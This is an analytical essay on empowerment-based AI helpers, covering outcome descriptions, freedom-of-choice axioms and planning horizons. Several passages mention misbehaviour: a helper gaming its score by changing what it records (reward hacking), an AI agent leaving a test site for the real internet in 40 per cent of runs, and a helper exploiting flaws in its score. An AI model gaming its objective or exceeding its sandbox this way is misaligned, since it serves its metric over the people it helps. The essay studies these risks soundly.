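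Researchers also differ on whether the route counts as well as the destination, as in the case of door D. Du and colleagues use the state at the end of the run, while Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the complete sequence of states. The two measures can rank the same pair of places differently. Suppose a person starts either in the middle of a long corridor or in the middle column of a closed room two squares wide and three squares long, and three times in a row may stay put or step to a neighbouring square. They can finish on seven squares in the corridor and six in the room, so the corridor scores higher by end points (2.81 bits against 2.58). But they can take 27 different paths in the corridor and 48 in the room, so the room scores higher by paths (5.58 bits against 4.75). A helper that chose between the two by counting paths would therefore put the person in the closed room.

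Some designers leave out variables on purpose. *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control* (2021) divides a robot's state into the agent's own part, such as the position of its gripper, and its surroundings, such as an object on the table. The robot is rewarded for the information that the two parts share. The paper proves that this reward equals the information shared between the robot's actions and its surroundings if each action corresponds to exactly one gripper position. The robot gets no reward for waving its gripper in empty air, which suits a robot that has to learn to handle objects. But a helper that scored a person this way would get no credit for easing a stiff shoulder, unless the person could then move more things.

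### A helper that can change its own description

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the helper and the person share one state space, so the helper's observations also serve as the description of the person's outcomes. The paper warns that a helper that can restrict its own observations might engage in reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

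A coarser description of the current state can raise the score. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to coarser descriptions of the later state. The person with the weekly timetable scored 0 bits when the recorded state included the day of the week and 2 bits when it did not. A helper that could stop recording the day would therefore gain 2 bits without doing anything for the person. The designers can prevent this by fixing what the helper records, which leaves the choice with them.

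The description also affects the paper's argument that effective empowerment promotes the person's reward. The proof assumes that possible rewards are evenly spread over the states, so that each state is equally likely to be the one the person values most. If the states are four rooms, the probability that the person's favourite is the study is 1/4. If the description also records whether each of three lamps in the study is on or off, the study accounts for eight of the eleven states, and the probability that the favourite state is in the study rises to 8/11. An even spread over states is therefore a different assumption about people under each description, and the theorem doesn't determine which description to use.

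### The person's own senses

In the original definition of empowerment, the agent's own sensors determine which outcomes count as different. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) still calculates empowerment this way, for a simulated agent that can't directly see where its food is. Differences between outcomes add nothing to the score unless they show up in the agent's future observations.

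A helper could apply the same rule to a person and count two outcomes as different when the person can tell them apart. This makes much of the question empirical. An optician can find out whether someone can tell a lit room from a dark one. For a person who can't, the switches would no longer be worth more than the fifth room.

For most people, though, the rule counts too many outcomes as different. A sighted person who remembers which lamps they left on can distinguish all 32 outcomes, so the switches still score higher, 5 bits to 2.32, even if the person never thinks about the lamps. The rule also leaves out things that people care about but don't perceive. Somebody who gives money to a distant hospital may never learn what the money paid for, and nobody sees their own will carried out. A helper that counted only what a person can perceive would get no credit for giving them control over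 either.

The assistant could also raise the score by adding to what the person perceives. Installing a carbon monoxide alarm would do this usefully, but a useless panel of lights showing every key the person pressed might well add more bits to the score.

Perhaps empowerment could also select an agent's senses. Klyubin and colleagues tried this with an evolutionary algorithm that placed sensors around an agent to maximise its empowerment. The agent lived on an endless grid with a marker substance that was strongest at the centre, and its reading showed which sensor detected the most marker. The algorithm produced sensors that located the centre in two dimensions when the agent started near it, but gave only the direction when the agent started far away. Nobody had specified that position or direction was worth sensing, so maximising empowerment can evidently yield useful distinctions without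 that guidance.

But the experimenters had to apply a small penalty for each sensor. By the data-processing inequality, extra detail never lowers the score, so without a penalty nothing in the score would stop the search from adding sensors. The size of the penalty then determines how detailed the description becomes. For a robot, the penalty might be the price of the hardware. For a person, it is hard to set the penalty without asking which distinctions are worth having.

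### What a learned description keeps

Designers of larger systems seldom list the outcomes by hand. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the general objective as mutual information between "some representations of" actions and of future states. A neural network often learns these representations from data.

The training task determines which distinctions the network keeps. The contrastive training that Myers and colleagues use favours any feature that helps to match a later state with the moment it followed. A lamp that stays on after somebody has left the room is an excellent clue, so the training favours keeping track of it whether or not anybody cares about the lamp. A small network or a short training run will presumably lose some distinctions without anybody having chosen which ones.

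One form of simplification avoids value judgments. Klyubin and colleagues look for the smallest set of contexts that leaves an agent's average empowerment unchanged. Roughly, two current situations can be grouped if the agent's actions have the same effects in both, so the agent may ignore the colour of the walls if it doesn't change what the actions do. This works because the procedure has a fixed standard to preserve, the agent's influence on a given set of outcomes. It can't simplify the outcomes themselves this way. The natural rule for outcomes would be to merge two if the person wouldn't mind which came about, and the helper would need to know what the person minds to apply it.

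### Descriptions drawn from language

Language models are another source of judgments about which outcomes differ, since they have learned from large amounts of text which things people treat as alike. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses one to measure how much control AI agents have in text environments. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a program that compares strings would count them as two. The paper's method therefore passes each observation through a pretrained text encoder, which turns sentences of similar meaning into similar vectors, and estimates effective empowerment from those vectors.

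They tested it on a small grid and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the correct answer. When they paraphrased the observations, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 on the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for the new method. Accuracy depended on the encoder, and a compact encoder could do better than larger ones.

Merging paraphrases requires no value judgment, because both sentences refer to the same square. The method failed when it counted differences that were real but irrelevant. In a simulated customer-service task for a shop, the AI agents completed only 3 to 7 per cent of their tasks, and the smaller models made up many kinds of invalid commands. Each kind produced its own error message, and the method counted this variety as control, so the smaller models scored higher than the larger one. On a web-browsing test, one model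 left the test site for the real internet in 40 per cent of its discussion-forum runs. The variety of outside pages inflated its score even though it was failing its tasks.

An error message about a missing field is different from one about an unknown customer, and treating both as the same failure requires knowing that the agent was supposed to be serving a customer. The encoder didn't have that knowledge, but empowerment still often tracked task reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 in three of the four web domains. However, Song and colleagues were measuring AI agents, not training a helper, and a helper that tried to maximise such a score would have an incentive to seek out cases where the score is wrong.

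Heitzig and Potham suggest a different use for language models. They would derive the set of goals a person might have from a language model's internal representations of states and goals, even though they want a helper to rely on the structure of its world model more than on meaning. They point out that deriving goals this way needs mostly statistical data about human goals and no data about the particular person. They also list a badly chosen level of granularity in the world model among the system's possible faults, because it could produce models that are "convenient" but inaccurate.

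Human goals tend to be coarse. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, we care whether a room is clean and not where each particle of dust lies. A description learned from language would probably capture that, and in one respect it would reduce the problem, since it would replace a guess about one person's wants with distinctions that many people make. But it would serve people with unusual needs less well. Most speakers would still describe a chair as beside the table after somebody moved it half a metre. A blind person who has memorised the room may walk into it, and a helper that treated the two positions as the same would have no reason to put the chair back.

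## Can options be counted without judging their worth?

Economists and philosophers asked which differences between options matter long before anyone built a helper. They wanted to say how much freedom of choice a person has, and the simplest method is to count the available options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that counting is the only method that satisfies three innocent-looking assumptions.

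### Three axioms that force a count

The theorem concerns option sets, which are finite lists of alternatives from which a person gets exactly one. Write *A* ≽ *B* if set *A* offers at least as much freedom as set *B*, *A* ≻ *B* if it offers more, and *A* ∼ *B* if they offer the same. The ranking must be transitive, so if *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C*. The axioms are:

1. Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice: {*x*} ∼ {*y*}.
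2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone: {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*}.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets leaves their ranking unchanged: *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *A* ∪ {*z*} ≽ *B* ∪ {*z*}.

The only ranking that satisfies all three puts *A* at least as high as *B* exactly when *A* has at least as many options.

A commuter's choices illustrate the proof. By the first axiom, {train} ∼ {blue car}. Adding a red car to both sets gives {train, red car} ∼ {blue car, red car}, by the third axiom. If we add a bicycle to both, the sets of three also tie. So swapping one option for another never changes a set's rank, and a series of swaps can turn any set into any other of the same size. The second axiom gives {train, red car} ≻ {train}, and adding the bicycle to both sides shows that three options rank above two. A larger set always ranks above a smaller one, because we can remove options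 from it until the sizes match, losing freedom each time, and then swap the remaining options for those in the smaller set.

Pattanaik and Xu called this way of counting "naive". According to van Hees's *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), they saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem, showing that at least one axiom had to be rejected. They were troubled by the tie between {train, red car} and {blue car, red car}, since a train and a car seem to offer more choice than two cars. They traced the problem to the third axiom, which ignores how much the new option resembles the options already in each set.

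Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traced the result mainly to the first axiom. He weakened the second axiom so that an extra option might add nothing, and the third so that it held in only one direction. The only rankings left were those that count options up to some limit and then stop. These rankings still ignore what the options are, because the first axiom treats all single options alike. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, showed that without the first axiom we can give each option a weight and compare the totals, but then somebody has to choose the weights.

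### Hopping home and stopping at traffic lights

The economist Amartya Sen rejected the first axiom. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2004), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, quote his example of somebody who wants to walk home from the office. Sen thought it absurd to say that this person has as much effective freedom when they may only hop home on one leg as when they may only walk. His argument also counts against the second axiom, because permission to hop adds little to the freedom of somebody who can already walk.

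Klemisch-Ahlert gives a harsher case, in which one option is a life with enough food and basic liberties and another is starvation under severe restrictions. Counting options gives the two equal weight, so a person with three different ways to starve would be ranked as freer than a person whose only option was the decent life.

Charles Taylor made a similar point about whole countries in 1979, in *What's wrong with negative liberty*. Communist Albania had abolished religion, but it probably had far fewer traffic lights per head than Britain, where people could worship freely. Londoners stop at lights every day, while only a minority worship in public, mostly once a week. If we only counted obstructed acts, Albania might therefore come out as the freer country. Taylor thought this ridiculous, because worship matters to people in a way that driving through a junction without stopping does not.

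These objections also apply to a helper that maximises capacity. In a deterministic world, capacity depends only on the number of distinguishable outcomes, so it ranks sets of outcomes exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem does. Somebody who can only walk home has 0 bits of capacity, as does somebody who can only hop. If the description records how the person travels, a helper could raise the score to 1 bit by replacing walking with a choice between hopping and crawling.

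A better description of outcomes solves part of this problem. If it records only whether the person gets home, hopping and crawling count as one outcome, and the helper gains nothing by offering both. But no description can make walking score higher than hopping when each is the only option, because the mutual information between actions and outcomes is zero when only one action is possible. To rank walking higher, the designers would have to add weights or some other measure of worth.

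Empowerment has one advantage over a simple count because it can take later consequences into account. A starving person will soon be able to do very little, so a helper that looks far enough ahead will give starvation a low score without any judgment about suffering. But this works only for harms that disable people. Looking ahead doesn't lower the score for hopping home in discomfort, because someone who hops home can do as much the next morning as someone who walked.

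### Carter's case for measuring quantity

The philosopher Ian Carter defends a measure of overall freedom that ignores the worth of the options. His defence relies on a distinction between the specific and non-specific value of a freedom, which Garnett (2015) sets out in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*. The specific value is the value of being free to do some particular thing, such as practise a religion. The non-specific value is the value it has simply as freedom. One reason to think freedom has non-specific value is that our judgments about which options are good may be wrong. Another is that everybody can learn from people who try ways of living that others think worthless.

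Carter can therefore agree that being able to walk is worth more than being able to hop and still deny that it gives somebody more freedom. Van Hees also holds that preferences affect the value of freedom but not how much freedom somebody has. This may be a good answer if the aim is only to describe freedom. But a helper acts on its score, and if the score omits specific value, the helper may spend its time enabling less valuable options, such as hopping.

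Carter measures freedom by the extent of the physical changes a person can bring about, counting combinations of actions as well as single acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains how he applies this to laws that threaten punishment. Such a law leaves the forbidden act possible but removes every combination of that act with the things the punishment would prevent. This suggests a reply to Taylor, since somebody who faces years in prison for worshipping loses all the combinations of worship with life outside, while a driver at a red light loses a minute. Albania could then count as less free without any judgment about how important religion is. But the result depends on the penalty. If a government charged worshippers a small fine, this measure would show little loss of freedom, though many believers would feel the loss strongly.

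A physical measure can also miss differences in variety. Carter argues that 21 brands of washing powder do not give a shopper three times the freedom of seven, because each extra brand adds little beyond the option of taking a different box off the shelf. Garnett replies by comparing a wine list of fifty varieties with one of fifty merlots. The first list offers a more varied choice, but drinking any of the wines has about the same physical effects.

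The economist Robert Sugden objects that even a physical measure depends on a point of view, and asks why we should prefer a physicist's view of change to a biologist's or an artist's. Carter answers that his measure is value-neutral but not value-independent. It favours none of the ethical views that people hold, but the reason to adopt it is that it serves liberal values such as autonomy and progress. Garnett largely accepts this answer. Carter's measure therefore depends on the value judgment that physical extent is the right stand-in for what makes freedom valuable. Designers who record only the positions of objects rely on a similar judgment, whether or not they have thought about it.

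### Counting different kinds of option

If variety matters, perhaps we should measure it directly. Someone who is sure the blue car is best may be mistaken, and Garnett points out that a train would then be better insurance than a red car. This is the argument from fallibility again, but here it supports having different options rather than just more of them.

Pattanaik and Xu later proposed grouping similar options and counting the groups. Van Hees objects that grouping ignores degrees of difference, so that a choice between a blue train and a red bus offers as much freedom as one between a blue train and a glass of red wine. Klemisch-Ahlert instead places the options in a space and compares the regions they span. On her measure, someone who may express only the two most extreme political opinions has as much freedom of speech as someone who may also express everything in between. She accepts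 this consequence, but van Hees finds it odd.

He tried to use exact distances and ran into contradictions. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three or four weeks, and a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest option already in the set.

1. Start with {1, 4}. Two weeks and three weeks are each one week from the nearest option, so {1, 2, 4} ∼ {1, 3, 4}.
2. Start with {3, 4}. One week is further away than two weeks, so {1, 3, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}, and by step 1, {1, 2, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
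3. Start with {2, 4}. One week and three weeks are equally far away, so {1, 2, 4} ∼ {2, 3, 4}, which contradicts step 2.

Van Hees found similar contradictions with other ways of measuring the distance between an option and a set.

Any measure of this kind also needs a distance between each pair of options. In an example by Lawrence Crocker, somebody who can become a poet or a baseball pitcher seems freer than somebody who can become a pitcher or a shortstop, another position in the same game. If we grouped careers by their first letter, the poet and the pitcher would be alike. Garnett argues that our practical interests are the reason we don't group them this way, so judgments of diversity depend on values. Simple counting doesn't avoid such judgments either. Van Hees shows that counting fits his distance-based axioms only if every option is equally different from every other.

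However, these values are often less controversial than judgments of worth. Garnett notes that two people may agree that a choice between two packets of contraceptives is narrower than a choice between a contraceptive and an abortion, even if they disagree completely about which choice is more valuable. A helper that used widely shared judgments of similarity would still face a reduced form of the value-learning problem.

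### What a reasonable person might prefer

Sen wanted to judge options by the person's own preferences, which would bring back the problem that goal-agnostic help is meant to avoid. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested an alternative in 1982, in the paper that first introduced the axiom about single options. As *Ranking Sets of Objects* explains, their approach judges options by all the preferences a reasonable person might have in the same position. An option is significant if at least one of these people would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. A new option increases freedom if it is significant and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged. For example, if someone can already walk home, the option of hopping home adds no freedom if every reasonable person would rather walk.

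Jones and Sugden proved that these rules conflict with the axiom about single options. Under the rules, adding the walk to the hop increases freedom, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, but adding the hop to the walk doesn't, so {walk, hop} ∼ {walk}. Walking alone must then offer more freedom than hopping alone, but under the axiom they tie. Sugden later argued that the rule about significant options doesn't fit every reason to value freedom. If the point of choosing is to exercise judgment, an obviously superior new option can leave less room for judgment. Effective empowerment can also fall when a superior option is added. Somebody who visits three rooms equally often scores 1.58 bits, but if the helper opens a fourth room that they always prefer, the score falls to zero.

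The value judgment here lies in the list of reasonable preferences, which Jones and Sugden take as given. Foster points out that if every possible preference ordering is equally likely, the value of a set can depend on its size alone. Suppose a person is equally likely to rank four rooms in any order, and their favourite is worth 4 points, the next 3, then 2 and 1. The best room they can reach is worth 2.5 points on average if they can reach one room, 3.33 with two, 3.75 with three and 4 with all four, whichever rooms those are. If we know that everybody ranks the cellar last, opening it to somebody who can already reach another room adds nothing. Counting is therefore reasonable for a helper with no information about what people prefer, but most designers have some. Heitzig and Potham's set of possible goals plays much the same role as Jones and Sugden's list, and somebody must also decide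 which goals to include.

### Is it good to have more options?

Even with a perfect way to count options, a helper that maximised the count would still act on a contested view, that it is good for people to have more options. *Positive and Negative Liberty* notes that Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls denied that freedom is valuable as such. In their view, we should protect particular liberties for other reasons.

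Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, goes further and argues, against what he calls a standard liberal claim, that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake. He imagines a person who might buy insurance, go without it or get it free. Since free insurance is clearly best, adding the other two options to it doesn't improve the person's freedom of choice. But having all three options offers at least as good freedom of choice as having only the options of buying and going without, which in turn offers better freedom of choice than having to buy. It follows that being forced to take free insurance offers better freedom of choice than being forced to buy it, although neither situation offers any choice. Gustafsson takes this contradiction as a reason to deny that freedom of choice has value for its own sake. He still accepts that it is often valuable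 as a means to other things, a view he considers fairly uncontroversial. That view justifies a helper that gives people useful options, but it doesn't justify maximising the number of options regardless of what they are useful for.

People who want to restrict their own options present a more practical difficulty. Suppose a gambler can spend the evening at a casino, a cinema, a café or a friend's house, and asks the helper to keep them out of the casino. This would reduce capacity from 2 bits to 1.58, so a helper that maximises capacity would refuse. A helper that maximises effective empowerment would also refuse if the gambler visited all four places equally often. But if the gambler went to the casino every night, and would divide their evenings equally between the other three places if kept out, the restriction would raise the score from 0 bits to 1.58 and the helper would agree. It would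 have the same reason to lock a church against somebody who worships there every evening and has not asked to be kept out.

Designers could tell the helper to obey requests of this kind, but they would then have to decide what it should do when the gambler asks at midnight to be let in. Choosing between the earlier and the later wish requires judging what is good for the gambler, and counting options can't settle that.

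The best argument for leaving values open is that doing so is usually less paternalistic than fixing them. If designers choose the wrong goal for somebody, the helper will push that person towards the wrong life, but if they only choose a poor way of counting options, the person can still refuse what the helper offers. Garnett imagines a dictator who at first permits only the liberties he thinks valuable and later allows a wide range of others. The dictator's own views determine what counts as a wide range, but the change is almost certainly an improvement for people who disagree with him.

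This is a good reason to prefer option-giving help when designers are unsure what somebody wants, but a weaker one when they have good evidence. Matthew Kramer, whom Garnett quotes, accepts that people make mistakes about which freedoms matter but says that their judgments are very often correct. Garnett therefore recommends combining the quantity of options with their variety and specific value, and deciding by argument how much weight to give each. Even so, a helper that gives much weight to quantity could be paternalistic towards somebody who wants fewer options. If a nun asked it to help her keep her vows, it would have a reason to keep showing her ways to leave the convent.

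## How far ahead should the helper look?

A nun's vows close off few options this afternoon but many over the rest of her life. How strongly an option-counting helper would resist them therefore depends on how far ahead it looks, and different horizons can lead to opposite kinds of help.

### Steps and discount factors

The simplest horizon is a fixed number of steps, *T*. Du and colleagues treat *T* as a hyperparameter, a setting the designer picks by hand.

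If *T* is small, the helper can fail to detect that someone is confined. Suppose a prisoner stands in the middle of a cell measuring three squares by three. In one step they can stay put or move to any of four neighbouring squares, so they score log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 2.32 bits. As Salge, Glackin and Polani point out, somebody in an open field would score the same. With three steps, the prisoner can finish on 9 squares and the person in the field on 25, so the scores are 3.17 and 4.64 bits. A helper therefore has a reason to unlock the cell if it looks three steps ahead, but not if it looks only one step ahead. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) gives this problem as the reason for counting several steps.

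There is no standard way to decide how many steps ahead the helper should look. Jung and colleagues say that for each experiment they "informally determined" the shortest horizon that produced "the desired effect". That is sensible for a demonstration, but it means that the researchers' idea of good behaviour determined the horizon. They also warn that the horizon, the length of a step and the amount of noise depend on each other, and that designers must choose them for each domain. Ten steps could cover a tenth of a second or ten days, depending on the length of a step.

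The other method uses a discount factor γ. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the number of steps to the later state, *K*, is random, with

$$P(K = k) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[K] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a factor of 0.9, the helper therefore looks 10 steps ahead on average, and with 0.99 it looks 100 steps ahead. Individual draws vary widely. With a factor of 0.9, about half fall within seven steps and about one in eight falls beyond twenty. There is no sharp cut-off, so a door eleven steps away still counts, which it would not with *T* = 10.

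In this objective, γ also discounts later steps, so it determines both how long an action's effects count and how far ahead the helper plans. Du and colleagues set these separately, with *T* in the score and a discount factor on the helper's rewards. Heitzig and Potham also use two parameters. How far ahead the helper plans affects how well it performs. When Myers and colleagues set the planning factor to zero, so that the helper took whichever action scored best at that moment, it did far worse than with a factor of 0.9.

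### Is the training worth it?

Suppose a person has 4 bits of options at every step if they stay as they are. If they train for a new job, they have 2 bits for five steps and 6 bits from then on. A helper that adds up discounted bits compares

$$\text{stay: } \frac{4}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{train: } \frac{2(1-\gamma^5) + 6\gamma^5}{1-\gamma} = \frac{2 + 4\gamma^5}{1-\gamma}.$$

The helper will support the training if 2 + 4γ<sup>5</sup> is greater than 4, which is true when its discount factor γ is above about 0.87. If it instead adds up undiscounted bits over a fixed number of steps, it will support the training when that number exceeds ten.

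With the same bits but a different length of training, the calculation gives the longest course that each helper would support:

| Discount factor | Average look-ahead | Longest training supported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | None |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 692 steps |

The threshold also depends on adding bits instead of options. In a deterministic world, 2, 4 and 6 bits correspond to 4, 16 and 64 options. If the helper added options, it would choose the five-step training whenever γ<sup>5</sup> exceeded one fifth, which means γ above about 0.72. At γ = 0.8, it would therefore choose the training if it added options but not if it added bits. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which of two states has more options at a given moment, but it changes how many later options make up for losing some now.

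Knowing how long a course takes and which jobs it leads to isn't enough to decide whether someone should accept five years with fewer choices. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) objects that empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon and ignores the agent's own discount rate. A helper could use the person's discount rate, but their patience is one of their preferences, so the helper would have to infer it from what they do. Someone who turns down a course may be impatient, but they may also be short of money or dislike the work. Using the person's rate would therefore bring back a small part of reward inference. Otherwise, the designers have to decide on the person's behalf how patient the helper should be, so the choice of horizon relocates the value-learning problem.

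### When every state is within reach

Perhaps the designers could avoid this decision by having the helper look as far ahead as possible. Suppose that a deterministic world has *n* states, that the person can get from any state to any other, and that they can also wait. Let *D* be the number of steps in the longest trip they would ever need, if they always take the shortest route. With *T* at least as large as *D*, they can go to any state and wait there until the time is up. Every state is then a possible end point from every starting point, so

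$$\mathcal{E}_T(s) = \log_2 n \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } T \ge D.$$

If the helper looks too far ahead, every starting point can get the same score. Salge, Glackin and Polani describe this effect in a maze of 100 squares. With five steps, the scores range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, because the person can reach 11 squares from the worst position and 46 from the best. With 100 steps, the person can reach every square from any other, so every position scores log<sub>2</sub> 100 = 6.64 bits.

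The assumption about waiting is necessary. Suppose a person in a row of three rooms has to change rooms at every step. Someone who starts in the middle can be in either end room after an odd number of steps, which gives 1 bit, but must be back in the middle after an even number, which gives 0. For someone who starts at an end, the pattern is reversed. A helper that looks 11 steps ahead would therefore place the person in the middle room, and one that looks 12 steps ahead would place them at an end. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses a similar case to show that the score need not converge as the horizon grows.

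If the person can wait but some trips are one-way, the score settles at log<sub>2</sub> |*R*(*s*)| as the horizon grows, where *R*(*s*) is the set of states they can ever reach from *s*. Moving to another state can't enlarge this set, because they could already reach anything reachable from there, and it shrinks the set only if they can't get back. A helper with a very long horizon can therefore raise the score only by changing the environment to make new states reachable, and can protect it only by preventing irreversible losses. Help that only saves time doesn't raise the score. If a lift breaks down and the person can still drag themselves up the stairs in an hour, repairing the lift adds 0 bits to the score.

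The score stays uneven if paths count as well as end points, as they do for Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. In the row of three rooms, if the person can wait, the middle room has about 1.41 times as many long paths as an end room. This gives it a lead of half a bit, which never disappears but becomes a tiny fraction of the total, because the total grows by about 1.27 bits with every step. But counting paths means deciding that routes matter, which was the difficulty with door D.

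Effective empowerment behaves differently over long horizons, because it measures the influence of one action at a time. Suppose a person tosses a coin at every step to decide which of two rooms to be in next. Their present choice settles the next state and has no effect on any later one. The probability that the randomly drawn later state is the room they have just chosen is 1 − γ/2, and the information between the two is

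$$I = 1 - H_2(\gamma/2),$$

where *H*<sub>2</sub> is the entropy of a two-way choice with those odds. This is 1 bit when γ = 0, about 0.007 bits when γ = 0.9 and about 0.00007 bits when γ = 0.99. Adding up the discounted scores for all later steps doesn't help much, since the totals for the last two cases are 0.07 and 0.007 bits. The person has the same control over their surroundings in every case, but the score gives them less and less credit for it.

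This fading creates a tension in the theory of Myers and colleagues. Their guarantee that effective empowerment promotes the person's reward holds only for discount factors close enough to 1, and the theorem doesn't give a threshold. The proof uses the fact that the distant future no longer depends on the present state or action if neither party changes its policy. The guarantee therefore applies where useful and useless help may score almost the same. A person with lasting aims is a partial exception, because an action can be a clue to an aim that will still affect where they are years later. The helper in the experiment with the greedy alternative planned with a factor of 0.9, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that is close enough.

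### A person who reacts to events

A helper can also undervalue the future because it assumes the person will follow a fixed plan. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge in the wind. The bridge is three steps long, with water on both sides and open ground at the far end. The wind sometimes pushes the agent onto a random neighbouring square, and an agent that falls into the water can do nothing more.

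If the agent had to choose its whole sequence of moves in advance, many sequences would end in the water. The score therefore drops on the way to the middle of the bridge, and an agent that always moves towards a higher score never crosses. *Process empowerment* lets each move depend on everything the agent has observed and done so far:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{PR}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\, I(S_{T+1};\; S_1,\dots,S_T,\, A_0,\dots,A_T \mid s_0).$$

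The maximum is now over rules for reacting, π, instead of fixed sequences. An agent that drifts to the left can step back to the right, so the score rises steadily across the bridge, and the agent follows it to the open ground. Without wind, the two measures are equal because the agent can predict everything it will observe.

Feedback determines whether this agent crosses at all, although Salge, Glackin and Polani expected in 2013 that it would make little difference in most scenarios. In a second experiment, the agent had to get around a horseshoe-shaped obstacle in a hallway. Both measures were calculated three steps ahead, but the fixed-plan version stopped working when the chance of a disturbance reached 0.2, while process empowerment still guided the agent past the obstacle. A helper that used the fixed-plan version might keep a person away from places they could manage well by watching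 where they step.

But process empowerment still takes *T* as given and scores the state at the end. It corrects a mistake about how the person acts but doesn't settle how much of their future should count. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) also lists the planning horizon as an input to the classical empowerment controller, alongside the model and the current state.

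The formula can also count luck as control, which would matter for a helper, because it includes the intermediate states among the things that predict the final one. Imagine a passenger in a boat without oars. The wind takes the boat to the left or right bank with equal probability, and it stays there. The bank it reaches predicts where it will be at the end, so the passenger scores 1 bit, although nothing they do makes any difference. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure mixes luck with control and suggest a purer version as future work.

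Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this problem with *directed information*, which counts at each step only the information that the person's actions add to that in the states so far. The passenger then scores 0 bits. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) extends the same quantity to any interval of actions and any interval of observations. This is more flexible than a single *T*, but designers have to choose two intervals.

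### Averaging over horizons

If no single horizon is right, the helper could combine many. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, define discounted empowerment as a weighted sum of the capacities for every horizon up to the length of an episode, *H*:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\lambda}(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\, \mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s).$$

Here 𝓔<sub>*k*+1</sub> is the capacity over *k* + 1 steps, and λ is a number no greater than 1 that gives longer horizons less weight. They argue that this removes the need to find a suitable horizon for each environment. To test it, they trained agents to seek high scores in a grid world, then measured how quickly the agents learned to reach each possible goal square. With a single horizon, the result depended strongly on its length, and very short and very long horizons both did worse than intermediate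 ones. The result hardly depended on λ, so they fixed λ at 0.95 throughout.

A plausible reason for this insensitivity is that almost every square in their grid has the same score at 32 steps. Terms that are the same for every square add a constant to the sum and can't affect which square scores highest, so the shorter horizons decide the ranking and λ mostly changes the constant's weight. The tasks were also alike, since each involved going to a square.

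The choice of λ matters when people's choices have lasting effects, as they often do. Suppose that a flat in the city gives somebody 1 bit more than a cheaper house in the country at each of the ten shortest horizons, and that the house gives 1 bit more at every longer one because the person can save money there. If *H* is very large, the house wins when λ<sup>10</sup> exceeds one half, or when λ is above about 0.93. The helper would therefore choose the house with λ = 0.95 and the flat with λ = 0.9. If the sum stops after fifteen horizons, the flat wins whatever λ is. Designers who average over horizons still have to choose the weights and where to stop. In a game, *H* can be set by when the game ends, but a helper in somebody's home would have no such natural limit.

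### Savings, commitments and children

A helper with a short horizon favours whatever gives a person more options immediately. It would clear the floor, steer the person away from corners, or steady a spacecraft so its pilot can control it for the next few seconds. It would also encourage someone to take out a loan if the money gave that person more choice today and the repayments began after the horizon.

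Designers often have practical reasons to keep the horizon short. With five moves available at each step, there are nearly 10 million plans of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. A short look ahead can also be a good guide to the rest of the world. Klyubin and colleagues found that squares in their maze with high scores over a few steps also tended to be close, on average, to all the other squares. But this works only if the world is much the same beyond the horizon. Salge, Glackin and Polani note that the relationship breaks down when the maze contains a box too far away for the agent to reach in time. A debt due next year poses the same problem for a helper that looks only a month ahead.

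Long horizons favour saving, safety and avoiding commitments, which can stop people from ever using what they have saved. Suppose somebody has a voucher for any one of four concerts, which run indefinitely. While they hold it, they have five possible outcomes, including not going. Once they use it, those options are gone. If a helper recalculates the score every day, keeping the voucher will always score higher than having used it. Enjoying the concert adds nothing to the score unless it enables the person to do more afterwards. A shorter horizon wouldn't solve this problem, because keeping the voucher scores higher at any horizon long enough to include going to a concert.

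Myers and colleagues include a more serious case among the risks of their method. A family that chooses to have a child has far fewer holiday options, but nobody wants a helper to stop families from having children. We can test whether some discount factor would give the right answer.

Let each step be a year, and suppose that a couple have to decide this year and are equally likely to decide either way. Without a child they will have 5 bits of options in every later year. With a child they will have 3 bits for eighteen years and 5 again after that. If the helper leaves the decision to them, their choice is worth 1 bit this year, but on average they lose 1 bit in each of the next eighteen. If it obstructs them, they lose the 1 bit now and keep 5 bits a year. The helper has a reason to leave them alone only if

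$$1 > \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{18},$$

which holds when γ is below about one half. But if the steps in the training example are also years, the helper supports that training only when γ is above 0.87. With these figures, no single factor would support the five-year course and also leave the couple alone.

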